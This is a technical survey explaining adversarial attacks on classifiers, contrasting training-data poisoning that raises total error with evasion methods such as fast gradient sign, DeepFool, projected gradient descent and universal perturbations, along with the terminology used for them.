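# Indiscriminate attacks that maximise a classifier's total error, and how they differ from pushing inputs across a decision boundary

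## The two kinds of attack and the words used for them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Much of the field concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier might label an email as spam or legitimate, or identify the type of road sign in a photograph. An attacker can make a classifier fail in two ways. An indiscriminate attack changes what the classifier learns, usually by corrupting its training data, so that it makes as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs. A boundary-crossing perturbation changes a single input until a trained classifier gets it wrong.

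Researchers use the same few terms for both kinds of attack, and two of those terms, "indiscriminate" and "targeted", have meant different things in different papers for about a decade.

### How a classifier reaches its answer

Most classifiers compute a score for every class and predict the class with the highest one. For a photograph of a road sign, the scores might be 2.1 for "stop", 1.4 for "speed limit" and −0.3 for "yield", so the classifier predicts "stop". Slight changes to the photograph shift the scores slightly, and larger changes may put the score for "speed limit" above the score for "stop". The inputs at which the predicted class changes make up the decision boundary.

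The classifier computes its scores from parameters, often millions of numbers, that are chosen during training. Training looks for parameters that give few errors on a set of inputs labelled with their correct classes. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly because it changes only when a prediction changes, so a small change to the parameters usually doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Training algorithms therefore minimise a loss, a smooth substitute that is large when the correct class scores badly. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. Attackers also use gradients. They can compute how the loss changes with the pixels of an image, or with the contents of the training set, and change those to increase the loss.

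Developers then measure the classifier's errors on a test set of inputs that weren't used in training. The result estimates the total error rate, the share of inputs from the normal test distribution that the classifier gets wrong. All of this assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data, which *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls stationarity. Both attacks break that assumption, one by altering the training data and the other by altering later inputs. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes this as a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm, the algorithm turns training data into a classifier, and the classifier then incurs a penalty for each error on a second batch of data. An attacker who controls only some of the second batch has to take the classifier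 as given, while one who controls some of the training data can influence which classifier the algorithm produces, and so can do damage even if the second batch is ordinary.

Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct class. The indiscriminate attacker chooses corrupted training data so that the f trained on it maximises the probability that f(x) ≠ y over ordinary inputs. The attacker who pushes an input across a decision boundary keeps f and x fixed and looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

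That change has to stay small, because replacing a picture of a stop sign with a picture of something else would be trivial. A norm measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01, an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 100. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) note that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits produce faint changes across the whole image, whereas an ℓ1 limit produces large changes in a few pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise. The largest change an attacker may make is called the perturbation budget.

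Attacks also depend on how much the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker might know: the training data, the features the system uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. A "white-box" attacker knows all four, which is the worst case. A "gray-box" attacker knows some of them, and can collect similar data, train a substitute model, and prepare an attack against it that will often work on the real system too. A "black-box" attacker has only the system's outputs. Biggio and Roli think this label overstates the attacker's ignorance. For example, anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what kind of pictures it was trained on.

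### Three axes, and then a fourth

The standard way of sorting attacks goes back to the 2006 paper, which had three axes.

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone. The usual names today are poisoning and evasion.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system. An availability attack stops the system from serving its legitimate users.
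- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few. An indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them.

Barreno and colleagues' longer 2010 paper uses spam filters as its examples. If an attacker sends spam padded with words from ordinary correspondence, a filter that trains on it comes to associate those words with spam and starts blocking normal mail. This causative availability attack is indiscriminate if the attacker wants to block legitimate mail in general, and targeted if the aim is to block one particular message. A spammer who swaps telltale words for synonyms is mounting an exploratory integrity attack, which is targeted if there is one advertisement to deliver and indiscriminate if any advertisement will do. Barreno and colleagues intended specificity to be a spectrum, with these cases near its ends.

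The definition of availability changed slightly between the two papers. In 2006 it meant so many false positives (harmless inputs that the system rejects) and false negatives (harmful inputs that it accepts) that the system becomes effectively unusable. In 2010 it meant denial of service, usually through false positives. The 2006 definition better fits an attack on the total error rate, since that rate counts both kinds of error.

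Later work kept the scheme and extended it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, set out a taxonomy for online learning, in which a system keeps updating as data arrive. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), lists privacy alongside integrity and availability as a possible violation. In a privacy violation, the attacker extracts confidential information about the model, its data or its users. Privacy attacks cause no errors themselves, but they can supply the knowledge that a later attack needs.

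Barreno and colleagues (2010) considered only two classes, remarking that the analysis of errors does not extend to more in any straightforward way. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues wanted to poison classifiers with many classes, where an input can be misclassified in more than one way, so *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) includes a fourth axis, error specificity. This axis describes whether the attacker accepts any wrong class (error-generic) or wants a particular one (error-specific).

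They also gave the two attacks different objectives. The error-generic poisoner maximises the loss on a set of clean, correctly labelled examples. The error-specific poisoner relabels those examples with the answers the attacker wants the model to give, then minimises the loss on the new labels. The attacker can keep the correct labels on inputs that should be left alone, so one formula covers both targeted and indiscriminate attacks.

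### Any inputs, or any wrong class

By 2017 the words already had a competing use. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) listed goals for an attacker who changes test inputs. These included "misclassification", which meant pushing the output to any other class, and "targeted misclassification", which meant forcing it to a chosen class. Here "targeted" describes the output the attacker wants, not which inputs are under attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues and Biggio and Roli both added footnotes declining to follow this convention, saying that it invites confusion with the older one.

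The footnotes did little to settle the terminology. People who work on evasion now ordinarily use the newer sense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, uses "targeted" for pushing examples of a source class into a chosen target class, as does *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). Some papers mix the two senses. *Divided We Fall* (2025) defines a targeted attack as one that degrades performance on specific inputs, and an untargeted attack, also called "indiscriminate", as one that aims at any misclassification. The first definition depends on which inputs are attacked and the second on which wrong labels count. An attacker who wants one specific photograph to receive any wrong label therefore fits both definitions, while an attacker who wants every photograph to receive one chosen label fits neither.

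A three-class example helps distinguish the axes. The road-sign classifier is tested on 300 photographs, 100 each of stop, speed-limit and yield signs.

Suppose an attacker poisons the training data to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind. This attack is indiscriminate and error-generic, and in principle it could make the classifier mislabel all 300 photographs. If the attacker instead wants every sign classified as "speed limit", the attack is still indiscriminate, because it singles out no photographs, but it is error-specific. Its total error rate cannot exceed 200 in 300, or 67%, because the 100 real speed-limit signs are classified correctly. To exceed that rate with chosen errors, the attacker would need a rotation, such as having stop signs classified as speed limit, speed-limit signs as yield, and yield signs as stop.

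Suppose the attacker cares about a single stop sign at a single junction. If any wrong reading will do, the attack is targeted and error-generic, though most evasion papers would call it "untargeted". If the classifier has to read the sign as "speed limit", the attack is targeted and error-specific. Either way, the attack raises the total error rate by at most one photograph in 300. Biggio and Roli give the example of a point surrounded by regions for three classes. The error-generic attack moves the point into the nearest wrong region, while the error-specific attack moves it into the chosen region, even if that region is further away. An error-specific perturbation therefore can't be smaller than the smallest error-generic one.

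Without the yield signs, the classifier can misread a stop sign only as a speed limit, so aiming for any wrong class is the same as aiming for a specific one. The attacker can still choose which inputs to attack. With two classes, a spammer who wants only false negatives (spam that gets through) is choosing inputs, namely the spam, even though this may look like choosing a kind of error.

The word "any" is also ambiguous, though this gets less attention. In the 2006 table, an indiscriminate causative attack on integrity succeeds if it permits at least one intrusion. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), a study of Android malware detection, likewise counts an attack as indiscriminate if any misclassified sample meets the attacker's goal. By contrast, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines indiscriminate poisoning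 as maximising the classification error on clean test samples. Causing one error anywhere is a far easier goal than causing as many errors as possible, and only an attacker with the harder goal is trying to maximise the total error rate. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* also has what are probably the clearest terms available, "sample-specific" and "sample-generic" for the choice of inputs, and "error-specific" and "error-generic" for the choice of wrong class.

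### The terms in NIST's taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to standardise the vocabulary. The current version of its report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2e2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It replaces the old split between causative and exploratory attacks with six capabilities: control of the training data, the test data, the model's parameters and the source code; the ability to send queries; and a "label limit" for attackers who cannot choose the labels on their poisoned data. This scheme covers attacks on a model's parameters, which the 2006 scheme, built around training data, did not clearly include.

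Error specificity is not a separate axis, and "targeted" changes meaning between chapters. In the evasion chapter it means that the attacker chooses which wrong class the model outputs, while in the poisoning chapter it means that the attacker chooses a small number of samples to affect. "Indiscriminate" is still used to describe availability poisoning, which degrades the model on all samples.

| What the attacker wants | Biggio and Roli | Cinà and colleagues | NIST, evasion | NIST, poisoning |
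|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on inputs in general | indiscriminate | sample-generic | no general term | availability |
| Errors on chosen inputs | targeted | sample-specific | no general term | targeted |
| Any wrong class | error-generic | error-generic | untargeted | no general term |
| One chosen wrong class | error-specific | error-specific | targeted | no general term |

### The empty cell

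Biggio and Roli summarise the main attacks in a table, with columns for the attacker's goal and rows for the data the attacker controls.

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test data** | evasion (adversarial examples) | – | model stealing, model inversion |
| **Training data** | poisoning that permits later intrusions, including backdoors | poisoning that maximises classification error | – |

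The two attacks sit in opposite corners of the first two columns, and the cell for availability attacks through test data contains only a dash. Biggio and Roli do not explain the dash, but their column headings suggest a reason. Integrity covers misclassifications that leave normal operation intact, and availability covers those that disrupt it. Someone who changes test inputs ordinarily changes their own, such as their malware or spam. The classifier is unaltered, so everyone else's inputs get the same answers as before.

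Barreno and colleagues come closest to stating a reason in their 2010 paper. They observe that exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system are uncommon, and suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service, and has no control over training, has better options. They still give examples of exploratory availability attacks. In one, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, and bounced messages and angry replies fill the victim's inbox. In another, an attacker fakes intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate machine, so that a prevention system blocks the machine. In a third, an attacker sends large numbers of images that are slow to process. None of these attacks depends on the classifier misclassifying a legitimate input.

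In NIST's scheme, Vassilev and colleagues now list energy-latency attacks in this position. An attacker needs only query access to send inputs that increase a model's computation and delay its answers. These attacks can also reduce availability without changing the total error rate.

For misclassification, then, the dash reflects an assumption about whose inputs the attacker can reach. An attacker between the users and the classifier who can alter every input could raise the error rate for everyone without changing the training data.

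## How an input is moved across a decision boundary

An attacker who leaves the trained classifier unchanged needs to know how far an input lies from the decision boundary and in which direction. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives both. Deep networks have no such formula, so attackers have to search for the boundary, and many of their methods apply the linear formula repeatedly.

### The shortest step in the linear case

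A linear classifier with two classes computes one score for an input x, g(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input feature, w·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The classifier predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the decision boundary is the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0. With two features the boundary is a straight line, and with more it is a flat surface.

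Adding a change δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. Among all changes of a given ℓ2 length, the ones that move the score most point straight along w or straight against it, and they move it by ‖w‖ times their length. The attacker has to move the score by |w·x + b| to bring it to zero. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and the shortest step that covers it is

δ = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖².

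For a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input x = (2, 1) has a score of 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. Since ‖w‖ is also 5, the input is at distance 1 from the boundary. The shortest step to the boundary is −(5/25)(3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). This step reaches the point (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0, and a slightly longer step in the same direction changes the predicted class. An attacker who could change only the first feature would have to lower it by 1.67.

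The best step depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, only the largest change to any feature counts, so the attacker lowers both features by 5/7, or about 0.71. Under ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes, the attacker lowers only the feature with the larger weight, by 1.25.

### Why many tiny changes add up

In the ℓ∞ case, no pixel may change by more than a limit B. The most damaging change adds or subtracts exactly B at every pixel, depending on the sign of that pixel's weight. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by B·m·n. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than B. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this result in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why such small changes fool image classifiers.

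For an image of 10,000 pixels with weights of size 0.1, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by 10. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves it by about 0.1, because most contributions cancel. So a classifier can handle random noise well and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

The argument holds only if the scores of clean images grow more slowly than n, the number of pixels. If every pixel of a clean image also pushed the score in the same direction, that score would grow as fast as the attacker's change to it, and extra pixels would give the attacker no advantage.

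A deep network has no single weight vector, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the same role near a given image. The fast gradient sign method computes this gradient once and takes

δ = B · sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, the method gives the worst possible change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It got 1.6% of clean images wrong and 99% after changes of 0.25 per pixel. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% wrong at the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. On a photograph of a panda, a change about as small as an 8-bit image can record was enough to alter the answer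 of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this linear explanation as generally accepted. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption, that an image and its altered copy lie in the same piece. They usually didn't, and the networks were less linear in the fast gradient sign direction than in random directions. This counts against the idea that networks are too linear. The fast gradient sign method can still work, because a gradient step only has to raise the loss, which doesn't require an accurate prediction of the rise.

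### DeepFool

The fast gradient sign method changes an image by the full amount allowed, even when a smaller change would alter the predicted class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the smallest change that alters the predicted class by repeating the linear calculation. Below, s_k is the score of class k, and c is the class the network predicts at the start.

1. At the current point, compute every class's score and its gradient with respect to the input.
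2. Treat the scores as linear. The boundary between c and any other class k is then flat, and its distance is |s_k − s_c| / ‖∇s_k − ∇s_c‖.
3. Find the class with the nearest boundary and take the shortest step to it, using the linear formula.
4. If the network still predicts c, repeat from the new point.
5. Add up the steps and multiply the total by 1.02, so that the input ends just past the boundary and not on it.

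The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For the road-sign photograph scored earlier, "stop" leads "speed limit" by 0.7 and "yield" by 2.4. If the gradient differences have norms of 0.5 for "speed limit" and 3 for "yield", the boundaries are at distances of 1.4 and 0.8, so DeepFool would step towards "yield".

On GoogLeNet, the ℓ2 norm of DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the fast gradient sign method was designed for an ℓ∞ limit and used the same limit for every image. An earlier method based on penalised optimisation found changes nearly as small as DeepFool's, but on one network it took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DeepFool.

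Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest change. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point to a flat approximation of the boundary. If the real boundary curves, the steps change direction, and their sum is longer than necessary.

The smallest ℓ2 change that takes an input to a decision boundary has to end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) found that DeepFool's changes often did neither. The researchers shortened these changes on ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, and the success rate fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length, so many of the changes were too long. The cosine of the angle between each change and the perpendicular to the boundary should be 1. It averaged 0.89 on a small network but only 0.14 on ResNet-18, which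 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees.

SuperDeepFool adds one step to DeepFool. After DeepFool crosses the boundary, SuperDeepFool finds the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point, keeps only the part of the change that lies along that direction, and continues from the resulting point. On a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this cut the median size of the change from 0.26 to 0.09 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 25.

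A change that meets the decision boundary at a right angle isn't necessarily the smallest one that reaches it. From the centre of an ellipse, the lines to the ends of the long and short axes all meet the edge at right angles, but only the ends of the short axis are the nearest points. A search that follows local gradients can end at a boundary point that isn't the nearest.

### The smallest change or the most confident error

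DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes. Other attackers have a fixed budget and want the classifier to be as wrong as possible within it. With y as the correct class, the two problems are:

- **Minimum change:** minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.
- **Maximum confidence:** maximise the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of y, both computed at x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ B.

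In both problems, x + δ must also be a valid input, such as an image with pixel values between 0 and 255. To get a particular wrong class t, the attacker requires f(x + δ) = t in the first problem and maximises the lead of t over every other class in the second.

In the two-feature example, both attackers move in the same direction. The first stops just beyond distance 1. With a budget of 2, the second continues to (0.8, −0.6), where the score has fallen from 5 to −5. In a deep network, the two may move in different directions, because the wrong class's score may never exceed the correct class's by much in the nearest region where the input is misclassified.

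The standard method for the second problem is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both their attacks and their defence. They maximise the loss, a close relative of the score difference above. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any pixel that has moved more than B from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit in four steps and stays there. If the sign flips on the way, the pixel turns back, a correction that the one-step method cannot make.

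The loss has many local maxima, so the method could in principle get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The maxima it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find maxima with much higher loss. Their experiments support this for the networks they tested, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

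Biggio and Roli argue that security tests should use the maximum-confidence problem, and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace the idea to early work on deep networks, which studied how sensitive the networks were, not how well they would withstand an attacker. A real attacker who can change an input up to some limit has no reason to stop at the boundary. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend attacking at a series of increasing limits and plotting the accuracy at each. They tested a robot's object-recognition system with a defence that rejects inputs unlike the training data. The defence helped against small changes but failed against larger ones, a failure that a test at one small limit would have missed.

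The two problems are closer, however, when only the number of errors matters. An attacker with budget B can cause an error on an input if and only if the smallest change that moves it across the boundary is no larger than B. Exact minimum distances would therefore give the number of errors at every budget. Confidence matters more when the attacker has imperfect knowledge of the classifier, because an example that barely crosses one model's boundary may not cross another's.

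### The methods that now find the smallest changes

No practical method computes exact minimum distances for large networks. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, because the attack might have missed a smaller change. Researchers therefore compare each attack with the smallest successful change that any of the attacks has found.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in this way, allowing each 2,000 passes through the network per image. An attack that always matched the smallest known change would score 100%. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool scored 41% or less under ℓ2, depending on the implementation, and the fast gradient sign method scored 63% under ℓ∞. The best attacks scored between 93% and 98%.

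Most of the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so that its size does not determine the step length, and take smaller steps as they proceed. One of them, APGD, is a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It was designed for a fixed budget, but Cinà and colleagues ran it at different budgets to find the smallest one at which it succeeded, and it was competitive with methods built for the minimum-change problem. Results also depended heavily on the implementation. Under ℓ1, one library's version of APGD scored 26%, against 91% for the original, because it used its passes on extra restarts.

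Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, asked which combination of attacks works best. They took seven methods, including APGDmin, a new version of APGD that shrinks its budget after a success and enlarges it after a failure. An algorithm divided up to 12,000 passes per image among the methods, favouring whichever improved the combined result most per pass. The researchers built the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. The table includes the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many input values change.

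| Norm | Best single attack on CIFAR-10 (Cinà and colleagues) | Best single attack on ImageNet (Cinà and colleagues) | Most passes in the combination (Scionis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | σ-zero | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | APGD | APGDmin 9,000; PDPGD 2,700 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, level with APGD | DDN | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD with chosen wrong classes | APGD with chosen wrong classes | APGDmin 7,500; PDPGD 3,500 |

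DDN, the leading single attack under ℓ2, received no passes in the ℓ2 combination, although it was one of the seven methods. This doesn't show that DDN is weak, because the algorithm favours methods that succeed where the others fail, and the two studies used different networks. SuperDeepFool was not among the seven. In its developers' tests, it found the smallest median changes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but ALMA beat it on a defended network for handwritten digits, with a median of 1.26 against 1.37. The best choice evidently depends on the norm and the network, so running several attacks is safer than relying on one. All seven methods need useful gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could still look stronger than it is.

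### How close the boundary lies

The measured distances to the boundary are very small. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found a median ℓ2 distance of at most 0.09, with pixel values between 0 and 1, for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values, so a change of 0.09 spread evenly over them would alter each by about 0.0002, or a seventeenth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. For a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, the median was 0.80, roughly nine times as large.

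These distances are measured in the direction where the boundary is closest. In most directions it is much further away, which fits the earlier calculation about random noise. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) cites earlier work that found the boundary near natural images to be flat in most directions and curved in only a few.

Their own experiments tracked the average distance from images to the decision boundary during training on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The distance was about the same for training and test images. It jumped after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while the test error was still improving, although one might expect training to push the boundary away from the data and leave a safety margin.

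Mickisch and colleagues considered two explanations, overfitting and a lack of capacity, and found evidence against both. Overfitting should have made the test error worse, but it did not. A lack of capacity should also have affected the same networks under adversarial training, with adversarial examples making up half of each batch, but there the distance stayed much higher. They suggest that the loss draws the boundary towards images the network still gets wrong, which an attacker has no need to move. Those images did lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and came closer as training went on.

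This study measured distance with DeepFool, which overestimates it, and by more on some networks than on others. If the overestimate shrank during training, the boundary would seem to approach the images even if it did not move. Mickisch and colleagues recommended checking the results with stronger attacks.

### Attacks that need only the predicted class

All the methods so far use gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to the model. An outsider may see only the predicted class. Small changes to an image usually don't change that class, so they don't show the outsider which direction to move the image.

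*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts on the wrong side of the boundary, with an input that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise or a picture of something else. The attack tries a small random move, mostly sideways and slightly towards the original image, and keeps the move only if the classifier is still wrong. Repeating this many times moves the input along the boundary to a point near the original image. On standard image tasks, the final changes were about as small as those made by gradient-based attacks.

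Boundary Attack needs many queries, and later methods reduced the number by estimating the gradient from the predicted classes. An attacker can find a boundary point by repeatedly halving the line between the original image and a misclassified one. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line. Small random changes near that point land on either side of the boundary. Averaging the changes that produce errors, and subtracting the average of those that don't, gives a direction roughly perpendicular to the boundary. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) reports that Boundary Attack++, which estimates the gradient direction from predicted classes, needs significantly fewer queries than the original attack.

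Staying on the boundary may waste queries. *Triangle Attack* (2021) dropped this requirement, then tested the effect of restoring it by adding a search for the boundary after every step. The success rate fell as the search used more queries, especially when the final change to the input had to be very small.

### Examples that transfer between models

An attacker can also avoid most queries by preparing the adversarial example on a substitute model. Biggio and Roli credit their own group with the first demonstration, in 2013, which used a substitute with the same learning algorithm as the target but different training data.

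Adversarial examples usually fool a network less often when they were computed on a different one. On CIFAR-10, the best defended network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under direct attack and more than 64% when the examples came from another model. Goodfellow and colleagues found the opposite with an adversarially trained digit classifier, which got 17.9% of examples wrong when they computed the examples on that network and 19.6% when they computed them on an undefended one. An attacker who knows the exact model should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so their single gradient step probably missed many of the defended network's errors.

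Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to linearity, since models that learn similar weights for the same task will be vulnerable to similar changes. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) adds that the gradients of different models resemble each other more on the decision boundary than at the original image. Its attack therefore moves to several points on the substitute's boundary, computes the gradients there and combines them. The real classifier's boundary was closer along the resulting direction than along the directions of competing attacks.

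## Causing as many errors as possible by changing test inputs

If an attacker can alter every test input, how much they can raise the error rate depends on how the perturbation budget applies. Each input may have its own budget, all inputs may share one, or the attacker may have to make the same change to every input.

### Error under attack

The total error rate counts the ordinary inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Error under attack also counts those that an attacker could make it get wrong. For a budget B, it is

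E[ max 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ], with the maximum taken over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ B.

The expression 1{…} equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E averages over the normal test distribution. Error under attack is therefore the expected share of inputs for which some allowed change produces a wrong class. The attacker may leave any input unchanged, so this share can't be lower than the total error rate.

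Suppose an attacker has n test inputs and chooses a change δᵢ for each, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ B, to maximise the number of errors:

1{f(x₁ + δ₁) ≠ y₁} + … + 1{f(xₙ + δₙ) ≠ yₙ}.

Each term in the sum depends on the change to one input, and the limit on that change doesn't depend on the others. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum by maximising each term separately, which means solving n independent boundary-crossing problems. Planning the changes together has no advantage, so Biggio and Roli optimise evasion attacks one input at a time.

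If the classifier already gets an input wrong, its error term is already 1 and the attacker should leave it alone. Pushing it across a decision boundary could correct it, and with two classes always would. If a two-class classifier has a 10% error rate, flipping every answer produces 90% error, while flipping only the correct answers produces 100%. The error rate under attack is the error rate without an attack plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within B of a decision boundary.

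### Sharing the budget

Ten correctly classified points lie on a line, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 from the decision boundary. Reaching the boundary counts as crossing it. If the attacker may move each point by up to 0.5, the five nearest points can cross, moving a total of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5. The other five could move a total of 2.5, but none would cross, because each is more than 0.5 from the boundary.

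If the attacker instead has a total distance of 5.0 to divide freely among the points, the average is still 0.5 per point, but some points can be moved further than others. Each point that crosses the boundary adds one error and uses up its distance from the boundary, so the best plan is to move the nearest points first. The nearest nine need 4.5 in total. The last point needs 1.0 and only 0.5 remains, so nine points cross.

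A third attacker has to move all ten points by the same amount in the same direction, again by at most 0.5. Let the points at odd tenths (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) lie to the left of the boundary and the others to the right. A shift of 0.5 to the right carries three points across, and a shift to the left carries two. Any shift that helps with one side moves the other side's points further from the boundary, so at most three cross. (Moving the boundary by 0.5 in the opposite direction would have the same effect.)

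These results come in the expected order: three, five and nine. An attacker with separate budgets can still apply a common shift, and an attacker with a shared budget of 5.0 can still give each input 0.5. With the same average allowance, an attacker can therefore always cause at least as many errors with separate budgets as with a common shift, and at least as many with a shared budget as with separate ones.

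A shared budget is realistic if a monitor checks only the average distortion of incoming data, or if an attacker has limited time to spend on a batch of messages. It also appears in distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of statistics and operations research that looks for decisions that work well under every probability distribution close to an estimated one. One common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving the test inputs by an average of at most ρ, without changing their correct classes, produces a distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original. The highest error rate among such distributions is the most that an attacker with a shared budget can cause.

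The match is exact except that a point's probability can be split. In the example, ρ is 0.5, and the leftover 0.5 of movement can move half of the last point's probability across the boundary, as if the attacker moved that point half of the times it appeared. This raises the worst-case error from 90% to 95%. Separate budgets correspond to another version of the distance, which limits the maximum distance that any probability moves instead of the average.

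Replacing the attacker's shared budget with a penalty on movement lets the attacker decide whether to move each input separately. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for every error and loses λ per unit of movement. A point at distance d is worth moving if λd is less than 1, whatever happens to the other points. At λ = 1, the nine nearest points are worth moving and the tenth breaks even, which reproduces the best plan. Defenders can use the same penalty in training. They subtract λ times the size of the change from the loss, instead of limiting every change to B, and let each training input move as far as the increase in loss justifies.

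### One change for every input

Shifting every input by the same amount worked badly on the line, but it can work very well in image classification. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single small pattern v that changes the predicted class of most natural images when added to them. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), the only technical difference from an ordinary adversarial perturbation is that v must be the same for every input. Once the attacker has v, attacking a new image takes one addition and no gradients or queries.

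The algorithm builds v from a set of sample images:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If v already changes its predicted class, skip it.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes x + v across a decision boundary, and add that change to v.
4. If v is now larger than the budget, project it back to the nearest point within the budget.
5. Pass through the images repeatedly until v changes the predicted class of a chosen share of them.

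On the line, these steps would undo one another. The point 0.1 to the left of the boundary needs a shift of 0.1 to the right to cross it. That shift leaves the nearest point on the other side 0.3 from the boundary, so the algorithm next moves v by 0.3 to the left, which returns the first point to its own side.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. They allowed it to change each pixel by up to 10 brightness levels out of 255. The fooling rate, the share of validation images whose predicted class changed, ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks that were standard at the time. All six were undefended, so these rates don't show how vulnerable a defended model would be today.

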